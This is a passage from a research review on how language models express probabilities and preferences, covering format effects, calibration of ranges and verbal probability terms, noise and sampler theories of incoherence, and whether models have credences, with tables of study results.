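|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.269 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.257 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.293 | 0.279 |
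| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.307 | 0.419 |

Five of the six models, including the most recent, Claude Haiku 4.5, were less coherent when they predicted their own answers. But the two questions are not equivalent. Someone who is 60% sure that a statement is true, and has to call it true or false, will call it true every time, so the right answer to the second question is ten out of ten. If new evidence lowers this person's credence to 40%, the right answer falls to zero out of ten. Bayes' theorem does not allow an update from 100% to 0%, so the test would record the largest possible error for a sensible respondent.

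Better frequency questions are about the world, for example "In how many of ten similar negotiations would there be a deal?" The results of *BASIL* are not evidence against questions of this kind. A model can also be asked for several estimates at once, such as the five weighted probabilities in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026).

### Probability words

Models often express uncertainty in words such as "likely". Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to turn eleven such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. They compared the answers with an earlier summary of 20 studies of people.

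All the models ranked the expressions much as people do but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 in the models and 37 in people. People disagree widely about that word, with some taking it to mean almost no chance and others about an even chance. The upward shift can mislead readers. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than a patient would, the patient will underestimate the risk when reading that side effects are unlikely.

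By one measure, the models were more coherent than people. The numbers given for "likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100 if the words are exact opposites. They added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number and asked for a word that fits it. In a new conversation, they gave the model that word and asked for a number that fits it. The table shows how far apart the two numbers were, on average, for some of the models.

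| Model | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |

Some error is unavoidable, because a model that chooses from k evenly spaced numbers will be off by 25/k points on average. GPT-5.5 used 15 different numbers, so it would have been off by about 1.7 points even if it had been perfectly consistent. A model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would be off by 25 points, slightly less than GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral 7B were.

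Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but also led to some odd mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and once gave an "impossible" event a 90% chance. In several trials, the small model gpt-oss-20b estimated how likely someone was to type the prompt, rather than interpreting the word in it.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how nine models put numerical probability estimates into words. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the chance of an event such as a flood. The model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. A score of 1 meant that the model used every phrase and that stronger phrases always went with higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and gave the same answer whenever a prompt was repeated. Most of the other models, which were smaller, did much worse.

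For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. Like the others, GPT-5.4 mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably put this kind of uncertainty into words, but the score may be too harsh because it penalizes a model for each phrase it doesn't use. A model that uses only two phrases can score at most 0.36 under one version of the penalty and 0.53 under the other, even if it puts every case in the right order. The cases were also quite similar. For events with about an even chance, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged from less than 2 percentage points to about 7, so "completely uncertain" would have been an odd way to describe any of them. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57.

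### Ranges for unknown quantities

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality, jobs and salaries. One was the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the best available at the end of 2025. Each answer consisted of a best guess and a 95% range.

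The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Larger models did better, with hit rates of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the errors were normally distributed around the best guess, and each model's ranges were all too narrow by the same factor, Opus would need ranges about 3.5 times as wide and Haiku about 16 times as wide. More reasoning widened the ranges but did not significantly improve the hit rate.

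The ranges were too narrow, and many were also too low on one set of health questions, where the median estimate was 18.0% and the true median was 40.3%.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the low hit rates. One prompt that Hobor and colleagues quote asks for a "95% confidence interval". In a survey report, this usually means the margin of error from questioning a sample instead of everyone. If 40% of 5,000 people say they have smoked, that interval runs from about 38.6% to 41.4%. A model that has learned how such reports look may give a range of that width around its own guess, even though the guess could be off by 20 points. Asking for "a range that you are 95% sure contains the published figure" would remove the ambiguity. Until someone compares the two wordings, it is unclear how much of the low hit rates is due to overconfidence and how much, if any, to misunderstanding.

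People are much less overconfident when they judge a range than when they state one. Hobor and colleagues only asked models to state ranges, so their results don't show whether this is also true of models. A researcher could easily test this by collecting a model's 95% ranges, showing it each one in a new conversation, and asking for the probability that the range contains the true value. If the average answer were close to the share of ranges that contain the true value, the model would be overconfident only when constructing ranges. If it were close to 95%, the model would be overconfident in both formats.

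### Principles and choices

A model's answers about its preferences can contradict each other, even though preferences have no true value to check against. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make. They asked 23 general questions in ten paraphrases each, then described specific situations in which the principle applied. If a model endorses a principle in all ten paraphrases but follows it in 63% of the situations, the gap is 0.37. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both models from early 2025.

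Many of these gaps are not contradictions, because the situations changed the substance of the question as well as its form. One general question was whether people care more about looks than about financial success when they choose a partner. In the matching situation, the model played Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and chose between two women. A model can give different answers about people in general and about Peter without contradicting itself. Another general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of its situations involved sacrificing two.

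### Rating one outcome or several

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) comes closer to a true format experiment, because it had models value gains and losses in several ways. When the models rated each outcome separately, each additional dollar changed the rating less as the amount grew, so going from $10 to $20 might change the rating more than going from $110 to $120. The models also gave gains more weight than equal losses, whereas people usually give losses more weight.

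Both patterns depended on the format. When the models could see their earlier ratings, or rated several outcomes in one prompt, the ratings rose in proportion to the amounts. When they chose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, the extra weight on gains largely disappeared. One plausible reason is that a model rating a single amount has nothing to compare it with, while a model given several amounts can judge how far apart the ratings should be. If so, a researcher measuring how a model values an outcome has to decide first what else to put in the prompt.

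### Prices inferred from choices

Researchers can infer how much a model would pay from many of its choices instead of asking it for a price. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real hotels in New York, then estimated how much a higher review score raised the chance that a model picked a hotel and how much a higher price lowered it. The ratio of the two effects is how many more dollars per night the model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale.

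On a hotel room of about $250, a point was worth $107 in GPT-5.4's choices and $500 in those of the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. Studies of human bookings put the value of a point between zero and about $61. Five small models had no measurable preferences because they picked the first hotel on the list 88% to 100% of the time.

Kireyev then varied the prompt for six of the models. Asking for written reasoning before the choice reduced the value of a review point for Phi-4 Mini from $1,020 to $147. Adding a sentence about the client raised it for Gemma 2 9B from $70 to $215. But the ranking of the models changed much less than the dollar amounts, and the correlation between each new format and the original was at least 0.60. The same was true when people judged psychiatric patients on two scales.

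In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used the same approach with hotel rooms in Hong Kong. The choices of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, implied that access to the hotel's club was worth HK$1,874 a night, compared with HK$437 for human guests. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer, at HK$849. Shortening the prompt's description of the club reduced Llama's figure to HK$864. Reusens and colleagues take this as a sign that hotels could sway a booking assistant by describing a feature in more detail. But the shorter description left out that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, and a club that might not include breakfast is worth less. A fairer test would lengthen the description without adding benefits.

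Whatever price a model puts on inconvenience, it should accept a strictly better option that is free, but models' choices can break this rule too. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) inferred how much money models require before they accept an inconvenience on a user's behalf, and found that most of them tended to reject or undervalue an option that was free and strictly better than the alternative. People are sometimes suspicious of free offers too, but the models' behavior means that a price inferred from their choices may be unreliable near zero.

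### The missing test of choice against price

There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model both chooses between two bets and prices each one, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) report a related result, that models that reason before answering reversed the usual human gap between selling and buying prices. Selling and buying prices can therefore differ in models too, but neither involves choosing between bets.

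Such models might pass the classic test by doing arithmetic. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models' preferences more consistent. Qwen3 4B, a small model that they studied in detail, switched sharply from a sure amount to a gamble as soon as the gamble had the higher expected value. A model like this would calculate expected values of £9.60 for Loomes and Pogrebna's safer bet and £12.50 for their long shot, then choose the long shot and also give it the higher price.

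A test with unknown odds would be more informative about credences. Between bets of equal expected value, Qwen3 4B strongly preferred one with a known 50% chance to one with an unknown chance. A model with that preference might put the probability of a bridge closure at 50% and still refuse to pay $50 for a ticket that returns $100 if the bridge closes. The price it would pay would then understate its stated probability. To measure the difference, a researcher could ask for the probability, the price and a series of choices between the ticket and cash in separate conversations, using events whose odds are not in the prompt.

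## Theories of what an inconsistent answer reveals

On average, Slovic and Monahan's participants put the probability that the same invented patients would be violent at 44% on one scale and 12% on another. The scales may have distorted a stable belief, or the participants may have had no particular probability in mind until they were asked. Slovic illustrates the difference with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, one calls them as they are, and one says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic agrees with the third umpire, arguing that people often construct a preference while answering the question.

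### A noisy report or a constructed answer

The two readings make different predictions, though not on every point.

| | Stable belief, reported with noise and bias | Answer constructed during questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one question | Answers scatter around one value | Answers scatter around a value that depends on the format |
| Comparing formats after many repetitions | Averages agree, or one correction per format reconciles them | Averages still differ, and the order of the options can change |
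| Familiar topics | Less noise, so fewer contradictions | More ready-made answers, so fewer contradictions |
| Averaging across formats | The result approaches the belief, apart from any shared bias | The result depends on which formats the researcher included |

Slovic expects people to construct preferences mainly when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. In a 1993 experiment on one such decision, between cleaner air and a better computer, 41% of participants chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. A noisy belief about an unfamiliar trade-off could also produce some reversals, so we can't use familiarity to tell which explanation is right.

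A change in how people rank the options is better evidence. In a 1988 study that Slovic describes, 67% of participants chose a road safety program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. Slovic suggests that choosing makes people look for a reason they can defend, while filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money. Random error around one preference would not produce this gap. The judgments about psychiatric patients look more like a stable belief on a distorted scale, because the ranking of the patients hardly changed.

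In the 1990s, two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Repetition alone had not been enough. Participants may have learned to report preferences they already had, or they may equally have formed consistent ones to avoid the penalties.

Even if one answer influences the next, that also doesn't prove that people construct their answers. *The samplr package* includes an example in which a choice shifts a later estimate toward or away from that choice, although both answers come from the same kind of mental sampling.

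### How random errors produce a bias

It may seem that random errors should cancel out. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, show why they need not. In their model, people judge a probability by counting remembered cases, but misread each case with a small probability d. The average answer for an event with probability P is then

(1 − 2d) × P + d

Suppose an engineer remembers 100 old bridges, 20 of which closed, and misreads 10% of them. On average, the engineer correctly counts 18 of the 20 closures and mistakes 8 of the 80 open bridges for closed ones. The engineer answers 26% instead of 20% because there were more open bridges than closed ones to misread.

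The same errors turn 80% into 74%, so the answers for "closed" and "open" still add up to 100%. But if the closures had four equally common causes, the answer for each cause would be 14% instead of 5%, and the four answers would add up to 56%. In general, the answers for n separate parts add up to (n − 1) × d more than the answer for the whole. The model therefore predicts the same pattern as support theory without assuming that a detailed description brings more evidence to mind.

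The model also predicts which combinations of answers should be free of bias. The rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Two terms are added and two are subtracted, so the extra d's cancel. Costello and Watts tested this with 83 people who judged 12 pairs of Irish weather events, such as "cloudy" and "cold". About half the answers for "A and B" were higher than the answer for A or for B alone, which breaks a basic rule of probability. The sum above still averaged only 0.66 on a scale of 100, though individual sums varied widely (standard deviation 27). In a second experiment, combinations with one uncancelled d were all off by about the same amount, as predicted.

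Half the participants in the weather experiment gave a probability, and the other half said how many days out of 100 would have the weather in question. The two groups broke the rules about equally often.

The cancellation doesn't prove that people misread memories, because any process that pulls all answers toward 50% by the same proportion would also give zero for the sum above. For example, someone who answered 50% to every question would get zero.

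### Ten mental samples and a cautious prior

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the pull toward 50% as good sense. They assume that people remember or imagine a few cases. With so few, the raw share can be absurdly extreme. Someone who has seen one throw at a coconut stall, and saw it hit, should not conclude that every throw will hit. A sensible person combines the sample with a prior, an expectation about probabilities held before seeing any cases. If M of N samples contain the event, the answer is

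(M + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the weight of the prior on each side. It works like adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives 2/3. The naïve sampling model of Juslin and colleagues, in which people report the raw share, corresponds to β = 0.

Take three outcomes that exclude each other and each have a true chance of 1/3. With ten samples and β = 1, the average answer for each outcome is

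(10/3 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 0.361

and the three answers add up to 1.083. With 40 samples they would add up to only 1.024. More samples make answers both more coherent and more accurate, which is how *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* accounts for a link between the two.

One reason to accept incoherent answers is that they can be more accurate. For one of these outcomes, the raw share of ten samples has an average squared error of 0.0222. The sampler's answer has an error of 0.0162, about 27% less, because the prior reduces random variation by more than it adds bias. For rare events, the sampler is less accurate than the raw share. If the true chance is 1%, the sampler's average answer is 9.2%, and its squared error is about seven times that of the raw share.

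On average, the sampler and the noise model give identical answers about single events if

d = β / (N + 2β)

which is 1/12 in the example. They differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. Zhu and colleagues tested these in two new experiments, and the average answers fitted the sampler better. The spread of individual answers favored the sampler if people use few samples, but possibly the noise model if they use many.

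A bias toward equal shares also predicts the same average. When a form lists only "yes" and "no", a person who puts weight w on equal shares answers w/2 + (1 − w) × P, which is the noise formula with d = w/2. The theories predict different averages only when the list changes. With seven outcomes, equal shares pull each answer toward 1/7, while the noise model and the simple sampler still pull it toward 1/2. Neither model by itself therefore fully explains the experiments on lists of outcomes.

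Large effects of the answer scale are harder for these models to explain. If we take the two averages for the psychiatric patients at face value, the noise model can turn one underlying probability into both 44% and 12% only if people misread at least 42% of cases on the first scale, and at 50% their answers would contain no information. The sampler also can't easily explain the survey in which people put the risk of human extinction at 1 in 15 million. With ten samples and β = 1, its lowest possible answer is 1/12, and it would need about 15 million samples to reach 1 in 15 million. People must be doing something else when they give such answers, such as placing the event among the examples on the form.

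### The sampler and language models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) looked for the same pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. The models estimated the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society, and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A but not B". As with people, when the estimates were added and subtracted, the totals were near zero only for formulas with equal numbers of plus and minus terms. The larger models' totals deviated less from zero.

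The language models' repeated answers also varied most when their average was near 50%, as people's do. The sampler predicts this, because a sample varies most when the event happens about half the time. The original noise model, in which a person reads every stored case, predicts equal variation for all events. But a version in which the person reads only some of the cases would produce the same pattern as the sampler.

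Zhu and Griffiths suggest a reason for the resemblance. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to inferring a hidden cause of the text and averaging over the possible causes. If the hidden cause is the probability of an event, the model is doing something like the sampler's calculation. They acknowledge that one assumption, that the order of items doesn't matter, may not strictly hold for words. They also assume that the model's answer accurately reflects the hidden probability, which is part of what the experiment would need to establish. A model that had merely learned to avoid extreme numbers could show the same shift toward 50%.

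A test on models from 2026 separates noise from lasting inconsistency. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records from which they had to infer something unstated, such as whether a newspaper is careful. In one problem, the chance that the paper is careful is 25.8%. The chance that a factory will close is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must then be

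0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 30.7%

Each model gave all these probabilities in separate conversations. Potash compared the direct answer about the factory with the answer implied by the parts, and repeated some problems in three wordings. The cause is noise if the gap changes with the wording and averages near zero, but the model's judgments really conflict if the gap stays on one side of zero.

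The table shows the results for five models in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Noise from rewording | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

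GLM and Gemini look equally inconsistent at first, but their persistent gaps may differ. The 95% interval for the persistent gap includes zero for GLM (0 to 0.25) but not for Gemini (0.10 to 0.40). These intervals overlap, so the evidence that the two models differ is only suggestive.

The persistent gaps varied from problem to problem, with small overall tendencies in opposite directions. Haiku's direct answers were usually higher than its answers about the parts implied, and Gemini's were usually lower. If all the models shared a pull toward 50%, their answers should have shifted the same way on the same problems. Potash concludes that the conflicts come from each model's training and not from a common shortcut. However, the study doesn't directly test the sampler, because it uses a different rule from those that Zhu and Griffiths checked.

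Larger gaps also went with larger errors in every model. Part of that is unavoidable, since two conflicting answers can't both be right.

### Whether a language model has credences

All this assumes there is a belief for the noise to distort. Keeling and Street separate three questions: what researchers mean when they attribute a credence to a language model, whether such credences exist, and whether current tests can detect them.

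They argue that researchers who say "the model is 75% confident" mean it literally, not as shorthand for a token probability or for a useful number that someone has extracted from the model. Many researchers say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and they worry that a model might only imitate a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model could have a real degree of confidence to misreport. A good reply is that a doctor or an engineer may not care whether the confidence is real, because a well-calibrated number is useful either way.

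Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that the credences exist. The best argument is that credences would explain what models can do, such as finding their way through a simulated building from text alone, but learned patterns in language might also explain these abilities. Researchers have also trained small programs to predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a statement is true. This shows that the activity contains information about truth, but not that the model holds a belief, let alone one that comes in degrees.

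The strongest reply starts from a different idea of belief. According to interpretationism, a system has particular beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's experiment, which used one hidden number per case, was a test of this kind. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even for a type of decision and a subject that the researchers had left out when fitting their formula. Allowing a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, though it should have if each format drew on its own belief.

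*From Evidence to Belief*, a 2025 study, similarly treats belief as a quantity defined by what it does, and tests whether a model's confidence follows the evidence. Confidence was high when the evidence given to the model fitted the question and low when the evidence was irrelevant.

These results don't settle the matter for someone who thinks a credence must be a mental state like a human one. If a simple formula calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease and recommends a test whenever the risk is above a threshold, its recommendations can also be predicted perfectly from one number, but few people would say that the formula believes anything. The disagreement is partly about whether such predictability is enough to show that something has a credence, and more experiments of this kind can't resolve that.

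Keeling and Street are more skeptical about detection, especially from token probabilities. Using only the probability of "Yes" leaves out other ways of saying yes, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Adding those and rescaling the "yes" and "no" answers to total 100% still leaves out "probably" and "unsure". If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one number.

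But a measurement can be useful without being exact. If a thermometer is off by a random degree, one can still learn how far to trust it. Smolin and Wilder treat every answer as a noisy measurement of this kind, and they found that a single written probability predicted the strongest models' other answers well. Their results also raise the question of whether a credence belongs to the model as a whole. Keeling and Street assume that it would be fixed in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. But if a model reaches different conclusions in different lines of reasoning, it may make more sense to attribute a credence to a single conversation.

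### What a token probability represents

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) make the narrower argument that even a perfect model's token probabilities need not be probabilities of events. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, "heads" need not have a 60% probability of being the next word.

- If the model's task is to continue a text as a person would, the answer is the share of similar texts that say "heads". Writers don't report events in proportion to how often they happen. Models tend to describe bananas as green, for example.
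- If the task is to guess the next toss, the answer is 100%. Always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).
- If the task is to state the chance of heads, the model should write "60%", and the probability of the word "heads" is irrelevant.

Training mixes these tasks. In the first stage, a model learns to match the distribution of its training text. Later stages reward good individual responses, which favors putting all the probability on the best one, although developers usually limit how far the model can move from the original distribution. So a token probability of 95% for "heads" could reflect a biased coin, writers' habit of choosing that word, or a sensible guessing strategy. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write the probability, unless someone has trained a separate estimator for the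 purpose. *Position*, the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the stronger claim that written probabilities are the only theoretically sound method.

One defense of token probabilities is that the first stage of training uses a strictly proper scoring rule: the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the training text reported every toss of the coin faithfully, the best token probability for "heads" would be exactly 60%. Wagner and Abend accept this, but think such text is rare outside toy examples. However, a developer could supply such text by training a model further on questions with known outcomes. Token probabilities can also be informative without being literal probabilities of events, just as a thermometer with the wrong scale still shows which of two rooms is warmer.

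A model that puts all its probability on the best response can still give a correct written probability, because always writing "60%" is correct when the chance is 60%. But the model produces that number by the same process as any other text, and since it learned from people's writing, it may write the number a person would, such as a round one. Wagner and Abend's argument shows that a written number is the right kind of answer to a question about chances, but not that the number is accurate.

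### Which remedy fits which cause

If there is a stable belief behind noisy answers, averaging many of them removes the noise but not the pull toward 50%, which needs a separate correction. The engineer who misreads 10% of cases will average 26% however often someone asks. Reversing the noise formula gives

(0.26 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.20

which is the original belief. Someone who doesn't know d can estimate it from the incoherence itself. In the example with three equally likely outcomes, the answers added up to 1.083. Under either model, the excess over 1 equals d when three outcomes cover all the possibilities, so d is 0.083. Correcting each answer of 0.361 in the same way gives 1/3. This works only if the pull is the same for every question, and Potash's persistent gaps were not.

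If people construct their answers in response to the question, averaging across formats cannot recover an underlying belief. The mean of 44% and 12% is 28%, but adding another scale like the one that gave 12%, with the same result, would lower the mean to about 23%. Neither mean is a better estimate of what the participants believed. Economists' habit of treating elicitation as discovery would then be misleading. Slovic quotes an earlier proposal that survey designers should work as "architects" building a defensible answer, not as "archaeologists" uncovering an existing one. For a probability, that would mean choosing one format for a stated reason, giving people time to consider evidence and alternatives, and checking the format against known outcomes where possible.

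With a language model, a researcher can test which case applies before choosing a remedy. The researcher asks each question several times in each of several formats, always in a new conversation, and checks whether the averages for the formats converge. If they do, more samples will help. If they stay apart by a constant amount, a correction for each format may be enough. If the gaps differ from question to question, as they did for Gemini and Haiku, neither will work, and the researcher should report which formats went into the average.

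## Tests on language models of remedies that change the question

Researchers can apply many remedies for errors in human judgment to a language model simply by changing the prompt, for example by asking for several estimates or for reasons to doubt an answer. The results vary widely. Having the model work through the arithmetic nearly eliminates errors on problems that supply all the numbers, and having it rate rival answers separately reduces its overconfidence about facts. Most prompts that tell a model how to forecast make little difference, and a few make its forecasts worse.

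### Several estimates in one answer

People give wider ranges when they have to put a probability on every bin, and they make smaller errors when they average two guesses. Asking a language model for several weighted estimates resembles both remedies. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives the example of Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and listing birds. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.9%.

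Jhang's earlier study, *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested this prompt on 15 configurations (models with particular settings). Each model read a photo caption and judged how likely a statement about the scene was to be true. In a separate conversation, it judged the same statement given an extra fact that made the statement more or less likely. Asking for five weighted estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) in all 15 configurations. It usually also made the models respond less to the extra fact. The table shows the three configurations that Jhang tested first.

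| Model | Extreme answers, one number | Extreme answers, five estimates | Average shift in the right direction, one number | Average shift, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |

Averaging changed the direction of many of OLMo's shifts. When a fact made the statement more likely, 17% of OLMo's single answers moved the wrong way, compared with 41% of its weighted averages. Averaging therefore did more than pull the answers toward the middle, which would have made the shifts smaller without changing their direction.

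Fewer extreme answers are an improvement only if the extreme answers were wrong. The caption dataset can't be used to check this, because it records the direction in which each fact should move the probability but not the correct probability. Jhang's November study therefore included problems with a calculable answer. Some required Bayes' theorem, and others required a weighted average. For example, if 60% of patients get a treatment that works 50% of the time and 40% get one that works 40% of the time, the overall success rate is 46%. Each of these came in two versions, one giving success rates and one giving failure rates. The table shows the average results, in percentage points, for four models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

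| Prompt | Error, Bayes problems | Error, weighted averages | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One number after step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the two kinds of error by 2.75 and 2.05 points and the gap by 3.88 points. When Jhang averaged the answers to the last prompt with equal weights instead, the results changed by less than 0.1 points, so asking for the weights, rather than using them, made the estimates worse. The study doesn't establish why.

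Asking for five weighted estimates instead of a single number reduced error on the problems that required a weighted average, but mostly because of one model, Gemma 4 26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points. The average error of the other three models rose by about 2.8 points. The test also used few problems, with 12 that required Bayes' theorem and eight pairs that required a weighted average.

The prompt can also make a model less certain when it should be sure. In another experiment, Jhang told models that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was. When asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single number, gpt-oss-120b gave answers 10.7 points further from 100%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave answers 4.2 points closer.

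Both studies have a single author, and nobody else seems to have repeated the test of five weighted estimates for one probability. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) provide the closest corroboration in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. They asked models to list the possible answers to a question and divide 100% among them. On multiple-choice questions, this lowered GPT-4.1's Brier score from 0.263 to 0.163 and the small Qwen3 4B's from 0.426 to 0.247, while accuracy barely changed. For questions without a fixed list of answers, the prompt included "None of the above". Leaving that option out raised Qwen's Brier score on those questions from 0.333 to 0.476.

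This supports the finding that listing several numbers curbs extreme confidence, but the numbers mean different things in the two studies. Wang and colleagues' models gave one probability to each of several answers, so raising the probability of one answer could lower the others. Jhang's models gave five probabilities to the same statement, and the task didn't specify how those should differ.

### Why five numbers are not five opinions

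A language model writes its second estimate with the first already in the text before it, and its fifth with the other four. The estimates therefore influence one another. Suppose single estimates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of n estimates that have a correlation of r with each other has a standard deviation of

10 × √[(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n]

If single estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging five independent estimates would reduce it to 4.5 points, but averaging five with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it only to 9.2. The model may also spread its later estimates around the first, as in the example of Tomasz, where they lie on both sides of 2%. The average then stays close to the first guess.

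Other tasks show how strong this influence can be. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes prompts that asked for 1,024 random values in one response. Some of the lists repeated every ten values. When the values were supposed to follow a normal distribution, the first value always fell within a very small range.

*Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compares requests for one imaginary survey respondent with requests for ten at a time. Asking for ten raised the average error in the correlations between survey answers from 0.183 to 0.278 for a Qwen model and from 0.187 to 0.415 for a Llama model. However, the ten-person requests reproduced the distribution of individual answers slightly better.

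Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found that a model's candidate answers were more diverse when it listed them in one response than when it produced them independently. Listing is therefore useful for finding possibilities that a single answer would miss. But if a model varies its numbers because the earlier ones are already in its response, the numbers are not independent judgments.

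### Rating rival answers separately

People give a cause more probability when a question names it, and language models can be suggestible in a similar way. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that knows nothing about someone called Kang Ji-hwan. It may give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method uses such conflicts to correct the model's confidence:

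1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates rival answers, called distractors.
3. It rates the original answer and each distractor in separate conversations.
4. The researcher adds up the ratings and, if the total is more than 100%, divides the original rating by it.

Suppose the model also gives 30% to 1985. The three ratings add up to 150%, so the corrected confidence in 1980 is 60/150, or 40%. The other two years get 40% and 20%. If the ratings had been 70%, 5% and 5%, which add up to only 80%, the 70% would stay as it is, because the right year may not be on the list.

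The correction assumes that suggestibility inflates all the ratings by the same factor. It also requires the claims to be incompatible. If the list contained both "born in 1990" and "born in the year 1990", each with 60%, the total would rise from 150% to 210%, although they make the same claim. A second, smaller model therefore checks which claims overlap. Here it would give each duplicate half weight, which would bring the total back to 150%.

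The full method averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original one. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers within groups of answers with similar confidence. The first four models answered trivia questions, and the last two answered harder factual ones.

| Model | Direct rating | Corrected rating | Full method | Sampled answers alone |
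|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.170 |

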